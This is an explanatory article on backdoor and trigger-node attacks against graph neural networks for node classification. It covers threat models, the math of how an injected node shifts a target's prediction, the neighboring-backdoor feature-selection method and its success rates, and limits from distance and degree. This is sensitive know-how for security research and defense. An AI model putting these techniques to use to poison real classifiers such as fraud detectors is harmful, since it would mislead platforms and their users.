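# Node-injection and feature triggers for backdoors in node classification

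## Node classification, message passing and graph backdoors

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers, accounts that follow other accounts, or payments that fund later payments. It computes a representation of each item, or node, from the node's own attributes and those of its neighbors. GNNs are often used for node classification, which assigns each node to a class, such as a research field for a paper or "genuine user" for an account.

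A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker plants in such a model through its training. The backdoored model classifies ordinary nodes about as well as a clean model, but assigns any node that carries a certain pattern (the trigger) to a class the attacker chose in advance (the target class). On a graph, the attacker can add new nodes and link them to the node under attack (trigger nodes) or change some of that node's own features (a feature trigger).

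Research on graph backdoors began with two papers that first circulated in June 2020. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) covers attacks on models that classify whole graphs, while *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020) covers attacks on the classification of both whole graphs and single nodes. Both use small subgraphs as triggers.

### The graph and the task

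Cora, for example, is a small citation network whose 2,708 nodes are documents. A link joins two documents when one cites the other. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every document, with a 1 where two documents share a link and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per document and 1,433 columns, which record the document's words without their order (a "bag of words"). Each document belongs to one of seven classes, which the model has to predict.

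Usually only a few of the labels are known. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 140 labeled documents from Cora, 20 per class and about 5% of the dataset. The training loss counts errors only on those 140, but the model also uses the features and links of the other documents. The task is called semi-supervised because the model learns from both labeled and unlabeled data.

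Kipf and Welling's experiments were transductive, meaning that the test documents were in the graph during training, with only their labels missing. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent until training ends. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec argued in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (2017) that working systems need the inductive setting because new posts and users constantly appear. *Self-Supervised Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes how researchers simulate this setting with a single graph, by hiding a random subset of nodes and their links until testing.

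Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, adopted the inductive setting for the same reason as Hamilton and colleagues. This setting makes the attack harder in one respect, because the trigger has to work on nodes the attacker could not see when poisoning the training data.

### Message passing

GNNs work by message passing, a repeated step in which each node combines its neighbors' representations with its own. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the simplest widely used version, and one layer of it computes

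H′ = ReLU(S H W)

H has one row per node and holds the current representations; in the first layer it is just X. W is a matrix of learned weights, the same for every node, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The graph enters only through S. To build it, one first links every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information, and then counts the links d(i) of each node i, self-link included. The entry of S for two linked nodes i and j is

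S(i, j) = 1 / √(d(i) · d(j))

and the entry for an unlinked pair is 0. Take a document with three citation links, so that d = 4. Its own features enter its new representation with weight 1/4. A neighbor whose only link is this one has d = 2 and enters with weight 1/√8, about 0.35, whereas a neighbor with fifteen links has d = 16 and weight 1/8. So a barely connected neighbor can count for more than the document itself.

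The usual model stacks two such layers:

Z = softmax(S ReLU(S X W₀) W₁)

Softmax turns each node's row into class probabilities. After the first layer, a document's representation depends on its direct neighbors, and after the second it also depends on their neighbors, whose features the first layer has already mixed into the direct neighbors' rows. A prediction's receptive field is the set of nodes whose features can affect it, and in a model with L layers it extends L hops.

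Two other architectures recur in the experiments. GraphSAGE, by Hamilton and colleagues, aggregates a fixed-size random sample of neighbors and then concatenates the result with the node's own representation, which keeps the two separate until the learned weights combine them. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which replaces the fixed entries of S with weights that the model computes from the features of the two linked nodes.

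Message passing can improve accuracy substantially. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) reports that on OGB-arxiv, a citation network of computer-science papers, a plain neural network using only each paper's text features reached 55.5% test accuracy, while a GCN, which also uses information from neighboring papers, reached 71.7%. Trigger nodes exploit the same reliance on neighbors that improves accuracy here.

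### What counts as a backdoor

Xi and colleagues wrote the attacker's two goals as a pair of equations for whole graphs, and they carry over to nodes. Let f be the clean model, f\* the backdoored one, t the target class, and v + g a node v to which the attacker has attached trigger g. The attacker wants, for any node v,

f\*(v + g) = t

f\*(v) = f(v)

The first equation expresses the attack's effectiveness, and the second expresses the condition that keeps it hidden. As Zhang and colleagues pointed out, a defender who checks the model on clean validation data would notice a large loss of accuracy and might not deploy the model.

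Experiments measure each goal with a ratio. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggered test nodes that f\* assigns to t) / (all triggered test nodes)

and clean accuracy is

clean accuracy = (untriggered test nodes that f\* classifies correctly) / (all untriggered test nodes)

Neither ratio matches its equation exactly. Two models can have equal accuracy and still disagree on many nodes, so unchanged clean accuracy is a weaker condition than the second equation. ASR can overstate the trigger's effect, because some test nodes already belong to the target class and the model may label them t without responding to the trigger. Zhang and colleagues counted only test graphs whose true label was not the target label. Without that exclusion, ASR can be above zero even when the trigger has no effect, which matters most when there are few classes.

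Dai and colleagues held out a random 20% of the nodes. They attached triggers to half of these to compute ASR and used the other half, without triggers, to compute clean accuracy. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) split their graphs the same way in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*.

A backdoor attacker poisons the training data to create a weakness in the model, then exploits that weakness with a trigger at test time. Two older kinds of attack act at only one of these stages. An evasion attack alters only the test input, so it has to find a weakness that the trained model already has. A conventional poisoning attack corrupts the training graph to make the model's predictions wrong, either in general or on chosen nodes, and needs no further action at test time.

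Dai and colleagues saw that this saves computation when there are many targets. Many earlier attacks search for the best links to add or delete for each target separately, and the computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. On a graph the size of OGB-arxiv, that means almost 29 billion pairs. With a backdoor, the attacker runs the computationally heavy optimization once and then only has to attach a trigger to each further target.

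### What the attacker knows and can do

Most of the node-classification work shares a threat model (the attacker's assumed knowledge and powers) that Pan and colleagues call gray-box. The attacker can read the training graph but does not know the architecture or parameters of the victim's model. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's, designs triggers that fool the surrogate, and relies on them to fool the victim's model too. Dai and colleagues used a two-layer GCN as the surrogate and attacked GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models.

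Before the victim trains, the attacker attaches triggers to a limited number of training nodes, called poisoned nodes, and sets their labels to the target class. Dai and colleagues also mention an attack by Xu and Picek that leaves the labels unchanged. The victim then trains normally on the altered graph, and the attacker later attaches a trigger to any node they want misclassified. The attacker needs no access to the training code or the model's weights. *Graph Backdoor* assumed a different attacker, one who tampers with the parameters of a pre-trained model and lets others download it, so its success rates do not carry over directly to this setting.

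The attack budget caps the number of poisoned nodes and the size of each trigger. Dai and colleagues allowed at most three nodes per trigger and between 10 and 160 poisoned nodes, depending on the graph. Pan and colleagues kept the three-node limit but poisoned more of the training graph, up to four times as many nodes. ASRs from the two papers therefore cannot be compared fairly, even on the same data.

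Trigger nodes and feature triggers require different attacker capabilities. To use trigger nodes, an attacker must be able to create new nodes and link them to the target, but need not control the target. In a citation network that treats links as undirected, anyone can create such a link by publishing a paper that cites the target. In a friendship network where users must accept friend requests, the attacker also needs the target user to accept.

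A feature trigger requires no new nodes or links, but it does require editing the target node's own attributes. It therefore suits an attacker who controls the target, such as a fraudster who wants an account to pass as genuine, but is poorly suited to attacking nodes that belong to others. During training, the attacker also needs write access to every poisoned node.

### The four common datasets

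Pan and colleagues tested on the same four graphs as Dai and colleagues. The average number of neighbors in the table is calculated from the node and link counts, except for OGB-arxiv, where it is the benchmark's own figure.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Average neighbors | Features | Classes | Poisoned nodes, Dai and colleagues | Poisoned nodes, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
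| Cora | 2,708 documents | 5,429 | 4.0 | 1,433 | 7 | 10 | 40 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 documents | 44,338 | 4.5 | 500 | 3 | 40 | 160 |
| Flickr | 89,250 images | 449,878 | 10.1 | 500 | 7 | 80 | 160 |
| OGB-arxiv | 169,343 papers | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | 128 | 40 | 160 | 565 |

Some of these numbers differ in other papers. Both backdoor papers give 1,443 features for Cora, but Kipf and Welling, and later Veličković and colleagues, give 1,433. *GraphSAINT* (2019), the usual source of the Flickr benchmark, lists 899,756 edges because it counts each link in both directions.

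In Flickr, two images are linked when they have something in common, such as a location, a gallery or users who commented on both, according to *How to Find Your Friendly Neighborhood* (2022). The links in the other datasets are citations. Flickr is also a hard dataset. Dai and colleagues measured 46.4% accuracy on the clean graph, so a backdoored model that maintains this accuracy is still wrong more than half the time.

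Backdoor experiments on OGB-arxiv use a random split, which is easier than the benchmark's official one. The official split trains on papers up to 2017 and tests on papers from 2019 onward. A GCN scores 71.7% on it, compared with 73.5% on a random split of the same proportions. Randomly hidden nodes resemble the training data more than later papers do, so the random split may overstate a trigger's effectiveness as well as a classifier's accuracy.

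### Could anyone do this outside a benchmark?

Dai and colleagues argued that a backdoor is more practical than an attack that rewires the links of existing users, since the attacker does not control those users. Their example is a social network that trains a GNN to detect malicious accounts. An attacker could register fake accounts as trigger nodes and link them to users. Many of the training labels come from user reports, so the attacker could supply labels too. Zhang and colleagues had made a similar argument about training data that a company crowdsources from its users.

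The story is plausible, but these experiments don't test it. The researchers write the triggers and false labels directly into the data of the four benchmark graphs, none of which is a network of accounts or takes its labels from user reports. In OGB-arxiv, a paper's authors and arXiv's moderators determine its subject area. For Flickr, researchers merged 81 image tags by hand into seven classes.

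A report accuses an account of being malicious, so false reports help an attacker who wants innocent users flagged. But the more obvious motive for attacking a fraud detector is to make fake accounts pass as genuine. That requires the poisoned nodes to be labelled "genuine", and it is hard to see how filing reports would provide that label.

The example also assumes that the fake accounts survive the platform's ordinary spam controls long enough to enter the training graph, and that the attacker can see that graph. Seeing the graph is easy for public citations but much harder for private friendships. Even then, the attacker has to turn a computed feature vector into a real object. With bag-of-words features, the attacker can change an entry by adding a word to the document. In OGB-arxiv, however, each paper's 128 features are averages of the word embeddings in its title and abstract, so an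 attacker who needs a particular vector has to write a text whose embeddings average to it.

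## How one injected node changes a neighbor's prediction

A trigger node can change a prediction only by changing the model's representation of the target node. The size of that change depends on the trigger node's features, which the attacker chooses, and on the weight the trigger node receives in message passing.

### The shift in the target's representation

Pan and colleagues derived a formula for this change in a simplified GNN, which passes messages like a GCN but has no ReLU and no learned weights between its layers. After L layers, node v has the representation

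h(v) = Σᵤ π(v, u) x(u)

where x(u) is the feature vector of node u, and π(v, u) is the entry for v and u in the matrix S multiplied by itself L times. In words, π(v, u) is the total weight with which u's features reach v. To find it by hand, take every path of L steps from u to v, counting a self-link as a step, multiply the entries of S along each path, and add up the results. A node outside v's receptive field has no such path, so its weight is 0.

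An attack can change the links, which turns π into π′, and the features, which turns x(u) into x(u) + Δx(u). Subtracting the old representation from the new one gives the shift:

Δh(v) = Σᵤ [π′(v, u) − π(v, u)] x(u) + Σᵤ π′(v, u) Δx(u)

The first sum is the effect of the changed links, which give the original features different weights at v. The second sum is the effect of the changed features, which travel along the new links. The formula is exact for this simplified model and covers both kinds of trigger. A feature trigger doesn't change the links, so the first sum is zero.

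To fit a trigger node into the formula, one can pretend it was in the graph all along, with no links and all its features at zero. Linking it to the target then belongs to the first sum, and filling in its features belongs to the second. (Pan and colleagues instead count the trigger node's features as original, which moves everything into the first sum. The total is the same.)

Even a blank trigger node has some effect, because its link lowers the weights of the target's own features and of its existing neighbors. If the target has four neighbors, d = 5 with the self-link. Adding the trigger node makes d = 6, and the weight of the target's own features in a single layer falls from 1/5 to 1/6. The attacker has hardly any control over this part of the shift but fully controls the part that comes from the trigger node's features.

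### Which shifts help the attacker

A large shift is no use if it moves the target toward the wrong class. Suppose the model computes a score for each class c as w(c) · h(v), where w(c) is a vector of learned weights, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p(c). Pan and colleagues showed that a small shift can raise the probability of the target class t only if

[w(t) − w̄] · Δh(v) > 0

where w̄ = Σ p(c) w(c) is the average of the class vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives to v. The dot product is positive when the shift raises the score of the target class by more than it raises this weighted average of all the scores.

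If there are only two classes and the model gives v a 90% probability of class c and a 10% probability of class t, then w̄ = 0.9 w(c) + 0.1 w(t), and the bracket becomes 0.9 [w(t) − w(c)]. So the shift has to raise the score of t more than it raises the score of c.

The proof uses the cross-entropy loss for class t, −log p(t), whose gradient with respect to h(v) is w̄ − w(t). A small shift therefore changes the loss by about [w̄ − w(t)] · Δh(v), and the attacker needs this product to be negative. Pan and colleagues state the result only for small shifts, but because the loss is convex in h(v), a shift of any size must meet the same condition to lower the loss.

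Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee that the prediction changes to t. The shift may be too short to change it. A long shift may raise a third class's score even more than t's, and w̄ barely reflects that increase if the third class starts with a probability near zero.

### Choosing the features of a single trigger node

*Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks* (2018) used a greedy algorithm to choose the links and features of fake nodes. It reached a success rate of 90% on average against a single target node and 78% against a group of 100. The algorithm optimizes the fake nodes for particular targets, whereas a backdoor trigger has to work on any target.

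Chen, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Neighboring Backdoor Attacks on Graph Convolutional Network*, found that one trigger node can do this even when the attacker never touches the training. They call their attack a neighboring backdoor. The attacker can read the weights of a trained GCN but cannot change them. The trigger is a single new node u, and the attacker activates it by linking it to a target node v. The features are binary, and the attacker may switch on q of them. The attack succeeds if, for every other class c, the margin

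m(c) = score of c − score of t

is negative, because t then has the highest score.

The ReLU between the two layers makes this hard to solve exactly, since the effect of one feature depends on which others are on. Chen and colleagues therefore drop it. The two-layer GCN's scores, before the softmax, then simplify:

S′ ReLU(S′ X′ W₀) W₁ → S′ S′ X′ W₀ W₁

X′ is the feature matrix with the trigger node's row added. Without an activation function between them, the two weight matrices can be multiplied into one, W = W₀W₁, with a row for each feature and a column for each class. The attacker can read from the entry W(i, c) how much feature i adds to the score of class c per unit of message-passing weight.

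The attacker controls only one row of X′, so the only part of the margin that the attacker can choose is

π′(v, u) Σᵢ x(u, i) [W(i, c) − W(i, t)]

where x(u, i) is 1 if feature i of the trigger node is on and 0 if it is off. There is one such expression for each class c. Chen and colleagues add them all up, which gives every feature a single number:

δ(i) = Σ_c [W(i, c) − W(i, t)]

A strongly negative δ(i) means that feature i favors the target class over the other classes taken together. The attacker must minimize π′(v, u) Σᵢ x(u, i) δ(i) with exactly q features on. Each feature contributes separately, so the attacker sorts the features by δ and switches on the q lowest. Chen and colleagues call this the linear graph convolution backdoor.

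The target node v affects the contributions of the trigger node's features only through π′(v, u), the positive weight it gives the trigger node u. This weight multiplies every contribution equally, so a low value shrinks them all in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The target's own features and those of its other neighbors add a fixed amount to the margin that the attacker can't alter. The same q features are therefore the best choice for every target in the graph, and the attacker can compute them from the model's weights alone, without seeing the graph. The target determines only whether these features shift the margin enough to change its prediction.

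This argument has two weak points. One is that it sums over classes. Suppose there are three classes, t, a and b. Feature 1 adds 3 to the score of t, 3 to a and −6 to b, so its δ is −9. Feature 2 adds 2 to t and −1 to each of the others, so its δ is −6. The method switches on feature 1 first. But if the model currently assigns the target to a, feature 1 doesn't narrow the gap between a and t, while feature 2 would narrow it by 3 per unit of weight. The method chooses the single set of features that works best against the other classes on average, which may not be the best set against the class the model assigns to a particular target.

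The other weakness is the missing ReLU, which the victim's model still has. ReLU sets some hidden values to zero for one node but not for another, so a feature that acts through one of those values helps against some targets and has no effect on others. How much this matters has to be tested by experiment, and Chen and colleagues ran their tests on ordinary GCNs with ReLU.

### A worked example

If an attacker links a trigger node to a target with four neighbors in a two-layer linear GCN, the target then has d = 6 and the trigger node, whose only link is to the target, has d = 2. The entry of S′ that connects them is 1/√(6 · 2) = 1/√12, about 0.29.

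The trigger node's features can reach the target in two layers by two paths. They can cross the link in the first layer and stay at the target in the second, which multiplies 1/√12 by the target's self-link weight of 1/6. Or they can stay at the trigger node in the first layer and cross in the second, which multiplies 1/√12 by the trigger node's self-link weight of 1/2. Together,

π′(v, u) = (1/6 + 1/2) / √12 ≈ 0.19

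Three quarters of this weight comes from the second path, because a node with a single link keeps half of its own features at every layer.

Suppose the blank trigger node is already attached and the model still scores class c 0.8 above the target class t. The attacker switches on two features, which favor t over c by 3 and 2. This reduces c's lead by 0.19 × (3 + 2), or about 0.96 with the unrounded weight. The lead is now about −0.16, so the model assigns the target node to t.

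An ordinary neighbor with four links has d = 5. If it shares no neighbors with the target, its weight is (1/6 + 1/5)/√30, or about 0.07. The trigger node's weight is nearly three times as large because its only link is to the target.

The size of the features matters at least as much. In a citation network, a real paper contains words that point to several classes, so much of its influence cancels out. The attacker can fill a trigger node with only the words that the model associates most strongly with the target class.

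### Searching with gradients

Chen and colleagues also adapted three known attack methods that keep the ReLU and use gradients to find good features for the trigger node. Each method links a blank trigger node to the training nodes and calculates how switching on each feature would affect the attack loss. The links exist only for this calculation, and the model is not retrained.

GB-FGSM, named after the fast gradient sign method for images, is a greedy algorithm. It switches on the feature with the most favorable gradient, recalculates all the gradients, and repeats until it has used the budget of q.

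GB-PGD (projected gradient descent) lets features take any value between 0 and 1 and improves them over 100 steps. It then treats these values as probabilities, draws 20 random binary versions, and keeps the best one that stays within the budget.

GB-IG (integrated gradients) averages the gradients at 10 to 100 points between a blank trigger node and one with every feature on. It ranks the features once by that average and switches on the top q.

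All three need the graph as well as the weights, and they are slower. On Flickr with 200 features, GB-FGSM took roughly 10,000 times as long as the linear method, which does little more than multiply two matrices and sort a list.

### How often the attack works

Chen and colleagues attacked two-layer GCNs on Cora, Pubmed, BlogCatalog and Flickr. The last two are social networks whose features are users' keywords or tags. This Flickr graph has 7,575 nodes and nine classes, and is smaller than the one later backdoor papers use. They trained each model on 10% of the nodes, tested on 80%, and averaged the results over five runs. The table gives the linear method's lowest and highest success rates across the possible target classes.

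| Dataset | Nodes | Features | Clean accuracy | Success, smaller budget | Success, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 5,196 | 8,189 | 72.4% | 82–95% (200 features) | 93–99% (400 features) |
| Flickr | 7,575 | 12,047 | 60.1% | 89–97% (50 features) | 98–100% (200 features) |
| Cora | 2,485 | 1,433 | 84.3% | 65–97% (50 features) | 94–100% (200 features) |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 500 | 85.0% | 73–89% (1 feature) | 98–100% (10 features) |

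On Pubmed, one feature on one injected node moves most test nodes into whichever class the attacker picks. With 30 features, the success rate is 100% for all three classes. The other datasets need many more features. Chen and colleagues describe the success rate as "almost 100%", which is fair for the right-hand column, but 200 features on Cora is 14% of the vocabulary.

The success rate also depends on the class chosen. With 50 features on Cora, the linear method succeeds 97% of the time for class 3 but only 65% of the time for class 6. All four methods succeed least often on class 6, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the class or the trained model rather than from any one algorithm.

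Dropping the ReLU lowers the attack's success rate only slightly. GB-FGSM, the strongest of the gradient methods, reaches 68% on class 6, against 65% for the linear method. In most other cases the two differ by a percentage point or less. GB-IG, which keeps the ReLU, usually does slightly worse than the linear method. On class 6, its success rate even falls from 80% to 78% when its budget doubles from 100 to 200 features. That may be noise, since the results varied widely between runs. It could also be because the method must use its whole budget, so once the helpful features run out, it has to switch on others.

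These figures are for the plain attack, in which the trigger node is linked only to the target. Chen and colleagues also varied the target's degree and the trigger node's links. They also tried a filter that allows only features that co-occur with the target's own, which makes the trigger depend on the target again.

### When the attacker cannot read the weights

Assuming that the attacker can read the victim's weights is realistic for a published model, but not for one that a company keeps on its own servers. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who trains surrogate models on the same dataset, with different initial weights, data splits and numbers of layers, and computes the trigger from these surrogates.

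On BlogCatalog, with class 1 as the target and 200 features, the linear method's success rate fell from 94.80% to 60.76%. The next table shows the method's results averaged over all target classes. The figures for known weights differ slightly from those in the table above because they come from a separate experiment.

| Dataset | Features switched on | Weights known | Weights unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
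| BlogCatalog | 200 | 91% | 57% |
| BlogCatalog | 400 | 98% | 73% |
| Cora | 50 | 85% | 76% |
| Cora | 100 | 95% | 89% |

Two models trained on the same task can rank the features differently, and this is a more likely cause of the loss than the linear approximation, since the gradient methods lost about as much as the linear one. A feature's weight depends partly on how strongly the word indicates a class in the data and partly on chance in training, so an attacker who picks the most extreme features will pick some that are extreme by chance. BlogCatalog has about 16 features per training node and Cora has about 6, so chance probably affects the weights more on BlogCatalog. This would explain why the attack transfers better on Cora, although two datasets are too few to confirm it.

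Chen and colleagues left GraphSAGE and GAT for future work. The derivation doesn't carry over to GAT without changes, because GAT's weight between two nodes depends on their features. Switching on a feature of the trigger node therefore also changes π′(v, u), and a simple ranking may no longer give the best set.

### Backdoor or universal evasion attack?

The neighboring backdoor leaves the training data and the model exactly as they were. Many researchers would not call that a backdoor.

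Chen and colleagues call the attack a backdoor because the model works normally until the attacker links the trigger node to a target, and then it outputs a class the attacker chose. The same trigger works on many nodes. They contrast this with earlier attacks on graphs, which usually compute a separate change for each target and aim for any wrong class rather than a specific one.

In *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*, Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) described an earlier attack that can be aimed at any node to make the model predict a chosen class. The attacker controls a few existing nodes of the target class, called attack nodes, and links two fake nodes to each. A gradient search then switches on the fake nodes' features one at a time, up to 25 in total. When the attacker links another node to the attack nodes, the fake nodes' features reach it through them, and the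 model tends to assign it to the target class. With three attack nodes and six fake nodes, the average success rate on Cora, Citeseer (another citation network) and Pubmed was 83%. The attack works in nearly the same way as the neighboring backdoor, but Dai, Zhu and Luo classed it as evasion.

The usual definitions agree with them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues for the US standards institute NIST, classifies backdoor poisoning as a poisoning attack and lists evasion separately. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* (2024) likewise describes graph backdoors as attacks that inject triggers into the training data. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) distinguishes backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which are single changes that fool a model on almost any input and act only at test time, on uncontaminated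 models. By that distinction, the neighboring backdoor is a universal perturbation in the form of a node.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) uses the term "natural backdoor" more loosely, for weaknesses that arise without any attacker, and *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) does the same for models that process program code. In the second paper, a natural backdoor comes from features of the training data that the model associates with an output through bias or spurious correlation. The words in a neighboring trigger also come from the training data, but many of them may be good evidence for the class. A GCN is supposed to treat a neighbor full of physics terms as a sign that a paper is about physics. The trigger node exaggerates this evidence, and the model cannot distinguish the fake neighbor from a real one.

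According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a universal adversarial patch may count as a "ghost" backdoor, one that exists even in a clean model. The review distinguishes such a patch from a real backdoor in two ways. The model determines what the patch looks like, whereas an attacker can choose any pattern as a real trigger, and the patch usually succeeds less often. The neighboring backdoor resembles the patch in the first respect, because its features come from the model's weights and it weakens when the attacker has to guess them. It resembles the patch less in the second, since its success rates approach 100% when the weights are known.

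"Universal evasion attack" is the more accurate name, because the attacker only finds a weakness that the trained model already has. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes adversarial examples from backdoors on the same basis. The unchanged clean accuracy is also less of an achievement than it would be for a poisoned model, because f\* and f are the same model.

The name affects what a defender should look for. This attack poisons no training nodes, so inspecting the training graph for them cannot stop it. Retraining from a new random start might weaken the attack, judging by the results with unknown weights. If the training graph were poisoned, retraining on it would teach the model the trigger again.

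## How distance, degree and model depth limit a trigger

In the worked example above, the attacker links a trigger node directly to a target with four neighbors, and a two-layer GCN gives the trigger node's features a weight of 0.19. The weight is smaller if the target has more neighbors or if another node lies between it and the trigger, and it is zero if the trigger is more than two hops away.

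### The limit at L hops

In a model with L layers, a trigger node more than L hops from the target is outside the target's receptive field, so its features cannot reach the target. This limit holds for any trigger features and any learned weights, with or without ReLU. It assumes that the model has finished training, because trigger nodes in the training graph can change the learned weights, which affect every prediction.

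In a GCN, a trigger node exactly L + 1 hops from the target has a small indirect effect on it. Suppose the model has two layers and the attacker links the trigger node to an existing node two hops from the target. If this raises the existing node's d from 5 to 6, the weight of that node's features at the target falls by about 9%. The attacker cannot steer this change through the trigger node's features. At L + 2 hops, the trigger node has no effect on the target.

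Within L hops, the weight is a sum over paths. If a user refuses the attacker's friend request, for example, the attacker might link the trigger node to one of that user's friends instead. Suppose the target and the friend each had four neighbors. The target has d = 5, the friend now has d = 6, and the trigger node has d = 2. In two layers there is only one path, from the trigger node to the friend and on to the target:

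π′(v, u) = 1/√(2 · 6) × 1/√(6 · 5) ≈ 0.053

This is a little over a quarter of a direct link's weight. The table extends the example to other positions and models. In the example graph, every real node except the 100-neighbor target had four neighbors before the attack, and there are no short loops.

| Position of the trigger node | Two-layer GCN | Two-layer model with mean aggregation | Three-layer GCN |
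|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a target with 4 neighbors | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Linked to a target with 100 neighbors | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.032 |
| Two hops from a target with 4 neighbors | 0.053 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Three hops from a target with 4 neighbors | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |

By the same calculation, the number of links to the target matters much more than the number of trigger nodes. Take a trigger of three nodes, the largest size that Dai and colleagues allowed, in a two-layer GCN. If the attacker builds a chain in which the target links to node A, A to B, and B to C, then A has a weight of 0.12, B has 0.08 and C has none. C even weakens the trigger slightly, because its link raises B's d and so lowers B's weight from 0.10 to 0.08. The three nodes together have a weight of 0.20, hardly more than the 0.19 of a single node. If the attacker links all three directly to the target instead, each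 has a weight of 0.16, or 0.47 together.

### Influence as a random walk

These weights come from a GCN without ReLU. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for models with ReLU. They define the influence of node y on node x as the sensitivity of x's final representation to small changes in y's input features. They add up the absolute values of the partial derivatives, then divide by the total for all nodes so that the influences on x sum to 1.

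Their theorem covers GCNs with mean aggregation, in which each node takes a plain average over itself and its neighbors. In a model with k layers, the expected influence of y on x equals the probability that a random walk of k steps from x ends at y. At each step, the walker stays put or moves to one of the neighbors, all with equal probability. For the target with four neighbors and a trigger node, a two-step walk can stay and then move to the trigger node, or move there and then stay:

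1/6 × 1/6 + 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/9 ≈ 0.11

This is the mean-aggregation figure in the table. The proof uses the chain rule to split the derivative into one term per path. Each term contains the 1/d factors along its path, and ReLU either passes the term or sets it to zero. Xu and colleagues assume that ReLU passes every path with the same probability, so this probability cancels out when they divide by the total.

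An attacker has reason to break that assumption by choosing features that ReLU tends to pass. The theorem also concerns small changes, which a trigger node full of carefully chosen words is not. Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of influence in trained GCNs with maps of random walks and found them similar, but did not measure how similar. The random walk is therefore a good guide to how influence spreads on average, though an optimized trigger may have more influence than it predicts.

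High influence also does not guarantee a successful attack. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, used the connection with random walks to choose which nodes to attack without seeing the model. Attacking the highest-scoring nodes raised the model's loss by a large margin but did not significantly raise the share of misclassified nodes. Returns diminished as they attacked more nodes, so they had to correct the scores for this.

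### Dilution by degree

In a two-layer GCN, the weight of a directly linked trigger node falls from 0.19 to 0.036 when the target node has 100 neighbors instead of four. To have the same effect on the target node, the trigger node's features must together favor the target class more than five times as strongly. An attacker who switches on the most useful features first needs more than five times as many features, because each additional one helps less.

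With mean aggregation, the weight falls much further, from 0.11 to 0.005. Xu and colleagues note that GCNs and mean-aggregation models give nearly the same result when the nodes at the two ends of a path have similar degrees. A trigger node with one link and a target with 100 neighbors have very different degrees, and here the GCN's weight is seven times the mean-aggregation weight.

But the GCN's advantage for the attacker is smaller than it appears, because the real neighbors' combined weight is larger at a well-connected target. In a single GCN layer, the trigger node has 24% of the total weight at the target with four neighbors and less than 2% at the one with 100. With mean aggregation, the shares are 17% and 1%.

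Chen and colleagues also found in their neighboring backdoor experiments that nodes with more neighbors needed more trigger features on average. They divided the nodes into four equal-sized groups by degree and recorded the smallest number of trigger features that changed each node's prediction to the target class. They suggest adding links to vulnerable nodes as a defense. This would dilute a trigger, but it would also dilute the node's own features, so the new neighbors would need to be good evidence for its true class.

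A trigger node also loses influence as its own degree grows. In a two-layer GCN where each target has four other neighbors, the trigger's weight at a target falls from 0.19 to about 0.007 if the attacker links it to 100 targets instead of one, so it is better to give each target its own copy. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025), which covers graphs with several types of nodes and links, uses an existing node as the trigger and likewise prefers one on the periphery of the graph, arguing that a sparsely connected node gives the model a clearer signal to associate with the target class.

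### Attention, pooling and depth

A graph attention network (GAT) has the same L-hop limit, but a trigger's influence need not shrink as the target's degree grows. At each node, softmax converts feature-dependent scores into attention weights that sum to 1. Suppose a target and its 100 real neighbors all get the same score. A trigger node then takes half the total weight in that layer if its score is about 4.6 higher, because ln 101 is about 4.6. Whether an attacker can find features that achieve this depends on the model's learned attention parameters.

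GraphSAGE samples neighbors, so it may miss the trigger node. If it samples ten of a target's 101 neighbors, it picks the trigger node only about one time in ten. One version of GraphSAGE takes the maximum of the sampled neighbors' values instead of their mean. If it picks the trigger node, any of that node's values that are larger than the other sampled neighbors' values pass through undiluted, however many other neighbors there are.

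More layers extend a trigger's reach but usually weaken its effect on nearby nodes. In the table, adding a third layer gives a trigger node three hops away a weight of 0.011 and lowers the weight of a directly linked one from 0.19 to 0.17. Xu and colleagues show that the loss depends on the surrounding graph. In a densely connected core, a random walk soon has almost the same chance of being at any node, so a deep model gives a trigger node there little more influence than any other. In a sparse, tree-like region, the walk and the trigger's influence both stay local for longer.

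Some deep models avoid much of this loss. Residual connections add a node's previous representation to its new one, so influence spreads like a random walk that stays at its current node more often. The jumping knowledge network of Xu and colleagues combines the representations from all its layers at the end. If it relies mainly on the early layers for a given node, a trigger next to that node can keep most of its influence even in a six-layer model.

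A trigger's reach is likely to be short in practice because a plain GCN often works best with few layers. Xu and colleagues tried one to six layers on Cora and Citeseer, and two layers gave the best GCN accuracy on both.

### Measurements of distance

Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, measured how an attack's success depends on the distance between the changed node and the target. The attack, which is not a backdoor, changes the features of one existing node so that a trained GCN assigns a different node to a chosen class. It computes a new change for each target. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) had called this kind of indirect attack an "influencer attack".

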